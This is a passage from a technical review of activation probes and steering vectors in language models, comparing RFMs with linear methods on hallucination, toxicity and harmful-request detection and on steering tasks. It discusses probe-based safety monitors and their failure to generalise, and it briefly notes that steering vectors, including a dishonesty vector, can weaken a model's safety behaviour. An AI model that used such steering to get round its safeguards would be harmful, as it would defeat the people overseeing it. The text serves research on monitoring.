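Combining all layers linearly raises the average by about 0.029, whether the predictor at each layer is linear regression or an RFM. Replacing linear regression with an RFM at each layer adds about 0.014. Using RFMs both at each layer and to combine the layers gives the same average as using linear regression for both.

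The linear combiner also gives the fairest comparison on two-class tasks, because it received one score per layer from both RFMs and linear regression. An RFM combiner sometimes received two or three scores per layer from RFMs but only one from linear regression, so any advantage for RFMs could come from the extra directions.

Logistic regression averaged 0.659 on its best single layer and 0.732 with all layers. Part of this deficit probably comes from its classification threshold. On FAVA, single-layer logistic regression had an F1 of 0.053 but an accuracy of 53.3%, so it flagged almost nothing. A lower threshold would have raised its F1 without changing the direction. Its untuned penalty may also have lowered its scores. It would be clearer which method ranks the texts best with a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example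 scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

The RFM's lead averages 0.014 but differs widely between datasets. On AgentHarm, RFMs beat linear regression on all three models, both with one layer and with a linear combiner. On ToxicChat, linear regression won all six of these comparisons. Excluding AgentHarm would put linear regression ahead by 0.009 on the single-layer average, while excluding ToxicChat would increase the RFM's lead to 0.035.

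### Three results up close

The differences can be narrow, as they were on HaluEval's questions. On Llama-3.1-8B with all layers combined, RFMs at both stages had an F1 of 0.939, against 0.934 for logistic regression and 0.931 for linear regression. With one layer, logistic regression beat the RFM, 0.927 to 0.917, so the RFM led with all layers only because it gained more from combining them. On Gemma-2-9B, logistic regression was ahead both with all layers (0.922 to 0.920) and with one (0.907 to 0.895).

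The RFM's largest lead over linear regression is on AgentHarm with Llama-3.3-70B, where it scored 0.850 and linear regression scored 0.669, each using a single layer. The RFM got 300 of 352 answers right and linear regression got 240, a difference too large to attribute to the choice of test items. But using all layers closed most of the gap, with linear regression getting 292 right, so the information was available to linear methods. Linear regression also did better with a single layer of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, getting 276 right. An unlucky choice of layer could explain its low single-layer score on the 70B model.

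On ToxicChat with the same 70B model, linear regression at both stages scored 0.754 (standard error 0.007) and RFMs at both stages scored 0.751 (standard error 0.015), so the two are indistinguishable. The choice of combiner mattered more with Llama-3.1-8B, where an RFM combiner raised the score from 0.645 to 0.722 when RFMs supplied the layer scores, and from 0.687 to 0.729 when linear regression supplied them.

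An RFM combiner can also lower the score. On AgentHarm with Llama-3.1-8B, using RFMs at both stages scored 0.689, compared with 0.814 for a single RFM layer and 0.815 with a linear combiner. No pairing was best in every test, and nobody could have known which would be best before seeing the test results.

### Small test sets

HaluEval-Wild has only 50 test items per split, and the accuracies vary by 5 to 7 percentage points from split to split. Chance alone would produce that much variation. For a detector that is right 60% of the time, the standard deviation over 50 items is

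√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07

Averaging over 20 splits gives a more reliable estimate than a single split, but the test sets overlap, so it is less reliable than testing on 1,000 separate items would be. It would help to know how much the difference between two methods varies when both are tested on the same splits, but the published tables give only each method's own spread.

On this dataset, an RFM with a linear combiner had an accuracy of 65.9%, ten points above linear regression at both stages, mostly because combining the layers lowered linear regression's accuracy by almost ten points. On single layers, the methods were about a point apart: linear regression reached 65.4%, the RFM 66.4% and logistic regression 66.5%. Combining the layers did not improve any of the three.

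The RFM combiner probably did much worse than the linear combiner because it overfit. For this six-class task, Beaglehole and colleagues gave the RFM combiner six eigenvectors from each layer's RFM. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the combiner had 252 inputs but only 250 validation examples to learn from, and its accuracy was 58.5%. The linear combiner used one eigenvector per layer, or 42 inputs.

HaluEval-Wild also accounts for a good part of RFMs' average advantage. With a linear combiner, leaving out HaluEval-Wild and AgentHarm reduces the difference between RFMs and linear regression to almost zero.

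FAVA has 100 test items per split. On Gemma-2-9B, RFMs at both stages scored 0.633 (standard deviation 0.050) and linear regression scored 0.580 (standard deviation 0.040). The methods are nearly tied on TruthGen, which has 474 items. On the 70B model, a single RFM layer scored 0.909, while linear and logistic regression both scored 0.907.

Beaglehole and colleagues used a single split for AgentHarm, so its results have no error bars. With 352 items, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about two points from the choice of test items alone. The choice of training examples adds uncertainty that a single split cannot measure. The ToxicChat error bars come from five divisions of the training data and one fixed test set, so they omit the uncertainty from the choice of test items.

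### GPT-4o as a judge

Beaglehole and colleagues also compared their detectors with judge models, which read the text and answer a question about it, such as whether a query would be harmful for an AI agent to execute. They used GPT-4o and the language models themselves as judges, and concluded that detection from activations was always better than asking the same model and mostly better than asking GPT-4o.

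| Dataset | GPT-4o, F1 | Best detector using activations, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 0.661 | 0.922 |
| FAVA | 0.660 | 0.633 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 0.404 | 0.648 |
| AgentHarm | 0.127 | 0.850 |
| ToxicChat | 0.544 | 0.754 |
| TruthGen | 0.899 | 0.909 |

The right-hand column gives the best result on Gemma-2-9B for the first three datasets and the best on any model for the others. The best detector used an RFM at each layer on FAVA, AgentHarm and TruthGen, and used linear or logistic regression on the other three datasets.

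GPT-4o had the highest F1 on FAVA but not the highest accuracy. LLM-Check, an earlier hallucination detector, classified 68.0% of the texts correctly, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4o and 66.4% for RFMs at both stages. These accuracies are within one standard deviation of each other. Beaglehole and colleagues say their method beats LLM-Check on FAVA, but on Gemma-2-9B this is true for F1 and not for accuracy.

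The AgentHarm score is a poor measure of what GPT-4o could do. GPT-4o's accuracy and F1 together imply that it flagged only about 12 of roughly 176 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, scored 0.575 on the same question. GPT-4o may have answered a different question from the one the experimenters intended, and a clearer prompt might have changed its score a great deal.

Some of the judges' entries also look like mistakes. GPT-4o has the same accuracy, F1 and error bars on both HaluEval tests, even though they contain different questions. Gemma-2-9B, asked directly about TruthGen statements, has an F1 of 0.887 and an accuracy of 51.9%, which can't both be right. If the F1 is correct, asking Gemma directly worked about as well as its best detector, which has an F1 of 0.888.

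Beaglehole and colleagues take the advantage over judges as evidence that the models "know more than they express in responses", as they write in a passage quoted by UC San Diego. Radhakrishnan similarly told MIT News that language models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed".

The comparison doesn't establish that the activations contain hidden knowledge, because the detectors had labelled examples and the judges did not. A detector trained on ToxicChat learns what that dataset's annotators considered toxic, whereas GPT-4o had only a one-sentence definition. A fairer comparison is with ToxicChat-T5-Large, a text classifier built specifically for ToxicChat, which scored 0.772, higher than every detector that used activations. The detectors came close to that score without fine-tuning a language model, which is a practical advantage.

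Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o since its release in 2024, so these scores cannot show how activations compare with a current judge. Newer comparisons use other kinds of probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes on Llama-3.3-70B that recognize high-stakes conversations. On kinds of data not used in their training, the probes performed about as well as prompted language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using much less compute.

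*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, summarizes a Google DeepMind comparison in which probes matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted classifier at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probes for most of the traffic and sending only 8% to Gemini gave fewer errors than using Gemini alone. A cheap detector can therefore be worth running even where a prompted language model is more accurate, and this applies to linear probes as much as to RFMs.

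### What other researchers have tested

Independent tests of RFMs as detectors are scarce. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large benchmark for steering and concept detection on two Gemma models, but it did not test RFMs. Simple statistical methods such as difference in means did best at detection. *Aggregate and conquer* has no detection scores for difference in means, so the two papers' results don't show whether an RFM detects concepts better than difference in means, the method that takes the least compute.

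Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared RFMs with logistic regression and difference in means as ways to generate training data. They computed concept vectors from 128 pairs of examples, used them to make a language model write toxic, sycophantic or false text, and trained a separate detector on that text. For three of four concepts, this gave a better detector than text obtained by prompting, although only 41 of 136 configurations beat prompting. The experiment did not test how well an activation's projection onto the vectors predicts a label.

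There also appears to be no independent comparison of RFMs with other nonlinear probes, such as small neural networks, on the same detection data. Beaglehole and colleagues did not make this comparison either, and they did not test a kernel predictor without reweighting. So when an RFM beats linear regression in their tables, the cause could be the reweighting or just the predictor's ability to fit nonlinear relationships.

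Other work combines layers without RFMs. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) criticize probes that read one layer at one token. They arrange the activations from all layers and tokens in a grid and process it with a type of network designed for images. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the way a probe combined tokens made a very large difference. Ordinary attention probes, which average over the tokens with learned weights, missed 88% of attacks hidden in long texts, while a probe that averaged within short windows and took the highest result missed 3%. No change of predictor in the RFM experiments had an effect of that size.

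High scores on one dataset may also fail to carry over to another. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) traced much of the success of leading hallucination detectors to a spurious correlation in the data. After this was corrected, the detectors did no better than supervised linear probes, and all the methods performed close to chance on new kinds of data. High accuracy also does not show that a probe's direction represents the intended concept, which matters to anyone who wants to use the direction itself. *Probing the Probes* found that probes deliberately built to exploit spurious correlations were almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

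Beaglehole and colleagues came closest to testing transfer with HaluEval's general queries. They trained the layer predictors on HaluEval's questions but fitted the combiner to the general queries, so only the directions had to carry over. On Gemma-2-9B, RFMs with a linear combiner scored 0.721, compared with 0.695 for linear regression at both stages and 0.602 for logistic regression. The test set had more than 2,000 items and the error bars were about 0.01 or less, so this is some of the better evidence that RFM directions can be more robust. Among single layers, though, PCA had the best score, at 0.687.

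## Does it steer language models better than difference in means?

RFMs don't consistently steer language models better than difference in means. RFM vectors were better at making models translate computer programs, but the two methods did equally well at making them translate sentences. In a later comparison on 11 tasks, difference in means scored higher on three of four models when the steering strength was fixed, and RFMs scored higher on all four when the strength varied with the text. Researchers who developed RFMs worked on all of these experiments.

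### Adding the vectors

To steer a model, Beaglehole and colleagues add the leading eigenvector of each layer's AGOP, c(ℓ), to the activation of every token t at that layer:

h′(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ, t) + ε c(ℓ)

All the vectors have length one, and ε is the same at every layer. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a push at one layer carries over into the later ones. With 32 layers and ε = 0.5, the pushes alone would add up to a vector of length 16 if they all pointed the same way, or about 2.8 if they were all at right angles to each other.

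Because the labels fix the eigenvector's sign, a positive ε steers toward the concept and a negative ε away from it.

The experimenters find the steering strength by trial and error. The right value depends on the length of the activations, since adding a unit vector changes a short activation much more than a long one. This is probably why the strengths tried on Gemma-2-9B were ten to twenty times those tried on Llama-3.1-8B. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* reports that too high a strength can make a model stop following instructions long before its text turns into nonsense.

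To steer toward two concepts at once, Beaglehole and colleagues add a weighted sum of their vectors. For answers that were both poetic and untruthful, they weighted the poetry vector by 1.2 and the dishonesty vector by 1.0, then multiplied the sum by 0.4. Unless the two vectors are at right angles, adding one also moves the activation along the other. Two earlier studies reported failures when combining vectors at the same layer. Beaglehole and colleagues' evidence that their combinations work consists of sample answers. Such vectors can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

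### Telling classes apart and turning one into the other

A direction that predicts labels may not be useful for steering. Beaglehole and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram of two ellipses, which could represent English and Chinese texts. A straight line separates the ellipses, and shifting the first in one direction moves it onto the second. But the shift direction is quite different from the one that separates the classes, and the classes overlap when projected onto the shift direction.

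For example, suppose that sentences in both English and Chinese vary widely along a first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 10, and hardly at all along a second, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that each Chinese sentence is shifted by (3, 1) from its English original. The second coordinate then identifies the language almost without error, so an accurate probe or RFM would return a direction very close to (0, 1). The shift is 72 degrees away from that direction, and a classifier using the projection onto the shift would be right only 57% of the time.

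If anything, the diagram supports using difference in means. Adding (0, 1) to an English sentence would place it among the Chinese ones but three units from its own translation, so the result might be a Chinese sentence with the wrong meaning. Difference in means estimates the shift from a sentence to its translation. With 200 unrelated sentences per language, the estimate's first coordinate would typically be off by about 1, and with matched translations it would be exact.

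Beaglehole and colleagues found that directions learned by classification steer well, but they call why this works a fundamental open question. For example, they see no prior reason why a direction that distinguishes English from Chinese, a trivial task because the scripts differ, should help with translation. They also don't know why adding one fixed vector per layer should be enough to translate anything.

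The training prompts may explain part of this. Each prompt asked for a translation and then ended halfway through a response in either the new language or the original one, so the last token's activation had to reflect which language the model was about to write. A vector learned from such activations could make the model write Chinese, leaving the translation to the model. In the tests, the prompt already asked for another version of the sentence with the same meaning, so the vector only had to change the language.

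The best direction for detecting a concept is also not always the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best detection directions were.

### Translating programs and sentences

The clearest success for RFMs came from steering models to translate Python programs into JavaScript. Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to rewrite a program, without naming a language, and added the JavaScript vectors. They then counted fragments typical of each language, such as "elif" for Python and "===" for JavaScript, and marked the translation as a failure unless most were JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the rest from 1 to 5.

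RFMs had the best ratings overall. Linear and logistic regression also did better than difference in means and PCA, and PCA produced no valid translations. To check GPT-4o's ratings, the team ran 15 randomly chosen programs that it had given full marks. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last one did so after the team deleted an extra curly bracket. A top rating therefore seems to be a reliable sign that a program works.

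Some of the gap could come from the range of steering strengths tested. The experimenters tried values of ε from 0.4 to 0.8 on Llama and from 4 to 9 on Gemma. A vector that points only partly in an effective direction needs a larger ε to have the same effect, so the best value for a weaker method may have been outside these ranges.

The advantage disappears with human languages. The team steered the same two models to translate 100 English sentences and questions into Mandarin, German and Spanish. GPT-4o rated how well each translation kept the meaning, from 1 to 4. The table shows the average rating across the three languages.

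| Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Linear regression | 3.84 | 3.82 |
| Logistic regression | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| Difference in means | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| PCA | 3.86 | 3.87 |

Individual ratings had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7, so with 100 sentences the average for one language is uncertain by about 0.02 to 0.07. Nearly all the differences in the table are too small to matter. The scale also makes it hard to tell the methods apart, because every method scored close to the maximum and the judge was told not to penalize awkward wording. PCA did as well as the others here, so its failure with programs does not mean it generally fails to find a language direction.

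### Newton, verse and product reviews

For other concepts, Beaglehole and colleagues mostly show individual answers. In one comparison, they asked Llama-3.1-8B three questions about Newton and steered each answer toward Isaac Newton or Cam Newton, whichever was less likely. When asked what Newton is known for and steered toward Cam Newton with RFM vectors, the model described his career as a quarterback with the Carolina Panthers. With PCA vectors, it described him as a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With vectors from linear regression, it credited him with the laws of motion and the first baseball.

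When RFM steered the model to treat Cam Newton as Isaac, the model wrongly gave his year of birth as 1646, although without steering it gives Isaac's as 1643. Linear regression also succeeded on that question, and the steered model presented Cam Newton as the author of *Opticks*. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that PCA and linear regression learned less specific vectors, but three questions are too few to establish this. The comparison also leaves out difference in means.

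Other examples have the same limits. When asked for advice on treating a cold or applying for jobs, the model wrote verse if steered with the RFM's poetry vectors. With vectors from logistic regression, it mostly wrote ordinary lists, and in one case it wrote nothing. In another example, vectors for the word "river" made the model describe a bank teller as someone who studies the environment.

In a larger experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM to predict customers' ratings from 1 to 5, then used its vector to steer reviews of "average" versions of 100 items. As they raised ε, the average rating moved from very negative to very positive, with moderate ratings in between. This shows that ε can control how much of a concept appears, but not that graded labels are necessary, because a sentiment vector learned from two classes can also be added at any strength. They did not test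 difference in means or any other method in this experiment.

### Larger benchmarks

The *Science* version of the paper covers 512 concepts in five classes, which MIT News describes as fears, types of expert, moods, preferred places and personas. According to the paper's abstract, larger models were easier to steer, and concept vectors transferred between human languages. These results concern how models represent concepts and don't show whether difference in means would have worked as well.

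*AxBench* leaves the question open too, because its steering tests included difference in means and linear probes but not RFMs. In those tests, prompting steered the models better than any method that changes activations. Deshpande and colleagues used RFMs, but only to produce training data for a detector.

### A strength that depends on the text

A fixed ε pushes every token equally hard, whether or not it needs the push. In April 2026, a team that included Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and Belkin proposed computing the strength from the activation instead:

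ε(h) = s·h + b

The concept vector stays the same, and only the amount added changes. For each layer, the team trained the vector s and the number b on ten examples per task to make the model more likely to produce the example answers, without changing the model's weights.

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* compares the two approaches on 11 tasks, such as writing in needlessly complex words, reasoning step by step and answering in Chinese and French. The prompts did not mention the desired behaviour. The team computed each concept vector from at most 200 labelled prompts and tested it on 50 others, using GPT-5 mini or an exact-match rule to score the responses. The table gives the average score over all tasks, out of 100.

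| Strength | Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Difference in means | 69.0 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 46.8 |
| Fixed | Logistic regression | 66.3 | 76.3 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| Fixed | RFM | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Contextual | Difference in means | 82.2 | 87.2 | 77.5 | 58.6 |
| Contextual | Logistic regression | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 58.9 |
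| Contextual | RFM | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |

With a fixed steering strength, RFMs did not have the best score on any of the four models, and their average score was within half a point of that for difference in means. With a contextual strength, RFMs beat difference in means by 2.9 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points on the smallest model to 6.1 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Each score averages 550 answers, so the choice of test prompts alone makes it uncertain by up to about 2 points. When the team repeated the experiment with four random seeds, the scores for RFM vectors had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.6 points, depending on the model. RFMs' leads of less than a point on two models could easily be due to chance, but the 6.1-point lead probably isn't.

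The team also tested DSAS, an earlier method that multiplies a fixed strength by the output of a classifier trained to detect when steering is needed. With DSAS, RFMs tied with difference in means on one model and led by at most 2.9 points on the others. The scores were about as low as with a fixed strength alone.

A high score with a contextual strength is weaker evidence for the concept vector than it seems, because s and b can account for much of the score themselves. On Llama-3.1-8B, they have 4,097 trainable numbers in total at each layer. When the team replaced the concept vectors with random directions, these scored between 23 and 36 with a fixed strength. With a contextual strength, one random direction per layer scored 72.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the RFM vectors scored there with a fixed strength.

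How much the direction matters depends on the task. For step-by-step reasoning, contextual steering raised the score by 52 points with RFM vectors and by 50 with a random direction. For needlessly complex words, the gains were 70 points with RFM vectors and only 7 with a random direction. Comparing RFMs and difference in means on tasks where a random direction has little effect would test the vectors better than averaging over all 11 tasks.

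A contextual steering strength helps little with simple changes of tone and vocabulary. With RFM vectors, it scored 87.5 for positive sentiment, against 86.0 for a fixed strength, and the fixed strength did better on complex words. The contextual strength helped much more with step-by-step reasoning, scoring 76.0 against 42.0. It also replaces the slow search over strengths, which cut tuning time on Llama-3.1-8B from 65 minutes per task to about 3.

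A contextual steering strength can also change sign within one answer. The team asked the model for a structured answer containing two rewrites of a text and one exact copy, and steered it with a single sentiment vector per layer. The steered model made the first rewrite negative and the second positive, and copied the original almost perfectly. A fixed strength ε could not do this because it pushes the whole answer in one direction.

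Steering toward one task can harm performance on others. Steering toward step-by-step reasoning with fixed-strength RFM vectors lowered average accuracy over all 11 tasks by 13.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 14.3 on Llama-3.1-70B. With a contextual strength, the losses were 6.5 and 5.5 points. The test used only RFM vectors, so it is unknown whether difference in means would have done more or less damage.

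Prompting a model for the behaviour is hard to beat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the published scores for ten of the tasks average 86.8 with a prompt that describes the task, 86.3 with contextual RFM steering and 64.0 with fixed RFM steering. On the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, contextual steering averaged 58.3, prompting 55.9 and fixed steering 52.5. *AxBench* also found prompting hard to beat.

### Steering music

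RFM vectors can also steer models that do not produce text. In *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) applied them to MusicGen, which generates music from a written description. They trained RFMs on synthetic clips with known notes, chords and scales, and called the resulting system MusicRFM.

The method needed several changes for music. Musical properties extend over time, so the team averaged the activations over the whole clip instead of using the last one. Steering all 48 layers equally spoiled the sound and weakened its match with the description, so they gave more weight to layers whose RFMs predicted the property well, or steered only those layers. They could also make the steering strength rise, fade or oscillate during a piece, for instance to let a note die away.

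The table shows how often the generated music had the intended property at the weakest and strongest settings, ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.60. It also shows how accurately a linear probe and an RFM recognized the property in the synthetic clips.

| Property | Chance | Linear probe | RFM | Steered, ε = 0.15 | Steered, ε = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 8% | 76% | 85% | 23% | 82% |
| Intervals | 8% | 62% | 98% | 12% | 22% |
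| Chord types | 25% | 83% | 98% | 27% | 34% |
| Scales | 14% | 16% | 96% | 15% | 18% |
| Chord progressions | 5% | 73% | 94% | 7% | 11% |
| Time signatures | 13% | 73% | 90% | 17% | 25% |

Steering had a strong effect only on single notes. It raised their success rate to 82%, while a measure of how well the music fitted its description fell only from 0.315 to 0.303. Naming the note in the description without steering gave a success rate of 44%, and doing both gave 95% at the highest steering strength.

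An RFM recognized the musical scale of a clip 96% of the time, but steering toward a scale barely raised the success rate above chance. The linear probe was also close to chance at recognizing scales, so the activations probably encode them nonlinearly. If so, there may be no fixed vector that leads toward a given scale, just as no fixed vector works for labels that depend on the product x₁x₂. Nonlinearity cannot fully explain the poor steering, though, because the linear probe recognized chord types well and steering hardly changed them either.

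Zhao and colleagues used RFM classifiers to judge whether the generated music had the intended property. These classifiers were separate from the RFMs that supplied the vectors, but they were trained on the same kind of synthetic clips and could make some of the same errors. The researchers compared the resulting success rates with those of written prompts, so we can't tell from them whether difference in means would have steered the notes equally well.

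## How much do the directions depend on the experimenter's choices?

Steering can depend more on which token's activation the experimenter records than on the method used to extract the direction. Davarmanesh and colleagues, who call existing steering methods "remarkably brittle", showed this in January 2026 on Llama-3.1-8B, using the 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues had collected.

### Four tokens at the end of a prompt

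The training prompts asked for the model's thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with a prefix that activates the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other half had no prefix. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. Because all four tokens come after the prefix, the activations at any of them can contain information about it.

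Davarmanesh and colleagues trained RFMs on each of these tokens in turn and changed nothing else. The table gives the steering scores in percent. The last row is for tokens chosen by a rule based on attention.

| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
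| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

No fixed token is best for every class. The closing marker works almost perfectly for moods but hardly at all for fears, so someone who used only that token could easily conclude that the model has no usable direction for fears. Beaglehole and colleagues used the closing marker throughout. In April 2026, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* still took the last token at every layer, citing earlier practice.

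These scores somewhat overstate how well steering would work for a user who has to choose one steering strength. GPT-4o judged the steered answers to five questions per concept, and a question counted as a success if any of several strengths worked.

### Tokens, labels and layers

The improved procedure relies on attention. At each layer of a transformer, a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. The attention weights, which add up to one, determine how much comes from each. Davarmanesh and colleagues treat a token's total attention to the prefix as a measure of how active the concept is at that token, and they use this measure in three steps.

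1. Choose a token for each layer. For each of the four tokens, add up its attention to the prefix in every prompt and note the highest total. Use the token with the highest value. With 32 layers there are 4³² possible combinations, far too many to test by steering.
2. Replace the labels. Instead of 1 for every prompt with the prefix, use the chosen token's attention to the prefix in that prompt. Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0.
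3. Choose which layers to steer. At each layer, shuffle the attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times and check whether the real attention to the prefix is higher than chance would produce, at a significance level of 0.01. Rank the layers by how often it is.

The second step replaces yes-or-no labels with soft labels. A prefix about fear of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky. Yes-or-no labels treat both prompts as equally good examples of the concept, but soft labels can give the second one less weight.

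On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing yes-or-no labels with soft labels raised the RFM's average score from 78.2% to 94.8%. The soft-label runs also tested ten steering strengths instead of six, but the extra strengths don't seem to explain the gain, because yes-or-no labels still averaged only about 78% with the wider range. The study's introduction describes the result as steering about 95% of concepts successfully, but the figure is the average share of questions on which steering worked.

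The third step added nothing on this model, where steering all the layers worked best. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, and steering half of them worked about as well. This test covered only 25 concepts.

Soft labels don't always help. On Llama-3.3-70B they raised the score from 74.7% to 83.0%, but on Llama-3.1-70B they lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many prompts, soft labels did slightly better on Llama-3.1-70B too, at 84.3% against 83.4%.

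Small changes to the token rule also matter. When Davarmanesh and colleagues ranked tokens by their average attention over all prompts instead of their highest attention in any prompt, the RFM's score for loved places dropped from 77.9% to 52.7%. Experimenters who use attention to pick the token therefore still have to choose how to rank tokens, although both rankings did better on average than any fixed token.

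### The methods compared at each token

The next table gives the average scores of five extraction methods, all with yes-or-no labels.

| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 |
| Difference in means | 49.4 | 24.3 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 74.4 |
| PCA | 49.1 | 24.2 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 73.8 |
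| Logistic regression | 55.1 | 26.8 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 69.7 |
| Linear regression | 34.2 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 34.6 | 50.8 |

With the tokens chosen by attention, RFMs score 3.8 points higher than difference in means, but switching from one fixed token to another changes the RFM's score by up to 34.7 points. Difference in means with well-chosen tokens scores higher than an RFM with any fixed token, so someone who uses the closing marker would gain more from changing the token than from changing the method. Only linear regression is far behind, and its 27-point deficit is smaller than the largest effect of switching tokens.

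Nearly all of the RFM's lead over difference in means comes from one class, experts, where RFMs scored 78.6% and difference in means scored 61.0%. Over the other four classes, RFMs averaged 78.1% and difference in means 77.7%, and difference in means scored higher on fears.

The comparison with soft labels is less complete because Davarmanesh and colleagues left out difference in means and PCA, neither of which accepts graded labels in its usual form. Linear regression rose from 50.8% to 83.5%, which narrowed its gap with the RFM's 94.8% to 11 points. Testing the graded version of difference in means, the covariance between activations and labels, would show how much of the 94.8% requires an RFM.

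### Would a second sample give the same direction?

Split-half agreement is one way to test whether a method would return a similar vector from different prompts, which steering scores don't show. The experimenter divides the examples into two halves, computes a direction from each, and takes the cosine between the two directions.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of sentiment directions in English and two West African languages, Hausa and Yoruba. They paired pleased and annoyed messages about the same topic, with four pairs for each of 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer and randomly split the other fifteen into groups of seven and eight, 100 times. Each split kept a topic's four pairs together so that a shared topic could not inflate the agreement between groups.

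On four models, the agreement of difference-in-means vectors at the last token was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. Classifiers still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. In Yoruba, a probe on the smallest Gemma 4 model was right 62.5% of the time at a layer where the agreement was 0.10.

Probe weights were less reproducible than differences in means. In English on the same Gemma model, agreement was 0.858 for difference in means and 0.516 for the weights of a logistic probe. If each half's direction is the true one plus independent random error, the agreement equals the square of each direction's cosine with the true one. The cosines would then be about 0.93 for difference in means and 0.72 for the probe. Difference in means had the higher agreement in all 23 combinations of model, language and way of reading the tokens.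 In 17 of them, the approximate 95% interval for the gap excluded zero.

This comparison favours difference in means in one respect, because Said and colleagues chose the layers where its vectors agreed most. They also used the same penalty for all the probes, and a stronger penalty would have moved the probes toward the difference in means. The data cover one sentiment contrast and only fifteen topics.

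High agreement between halves of the data does not guarantee that a direction represents the intended concept, because both halves can share the same bias. In one Yoruba condition, the layer with the most reproducible sentiment direction had an agreement of 0.943, but that direction was nearly identical (cosine 0.997) to one that separated long sentences from short ones. Said and colleagues rejected such layers.

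### What predicts unreliable steering

Agreement within the training data helps predict whether a vector will work. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted online in February 2026, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with difference-in-means vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

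Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. The steering vector is an average of activation differences between paired prompts, one with the behaviour and one without, and the first measurement is the average cosine between this vector and the individual differences. The second is the distance between the two classes' average projections onto the steering vector, divided by the spread within the classes. Datasets that scored higher on either measurement tended to show larger steering effects and have fewer questions on which steering backfired. Both measurements take little compute and can be made before any steering. Braun points out that the evidence is correlational, and it comes from one model and one extraction method.

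For most datasets, the vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from all 500. This somewhat overstates reproducibility, because the 100 pairs were among the 500.

Braun also trained vectors on seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt consistently produced vectors that steered better. With some kinds, ten training pairs were enough to produce a very stable vector, but the stability did not make steering more reliable.

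Very different vectors can therefore have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with J, the Jacobian of the model's outputs with respect to an activation. To a first approximation, adding a vector v changes the outputs by Jv. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so steering experiments cannot show which of them represents the concept. The effects are still similar if Jv₀ is only close to zero, and Shafran and Geva found that language models' outputs respond appreciably to only about 1% of the dimensions.

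Venkatesh and Kurapath then compared difference-in-means and PCA vectors for five traits on two models. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but automatic classifiers gave the resulting texts similar scores. This result needs some caution because, in the case with a cosine of −0.54, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions left sentiment at about the same level, which would also happen if neither had much effect.

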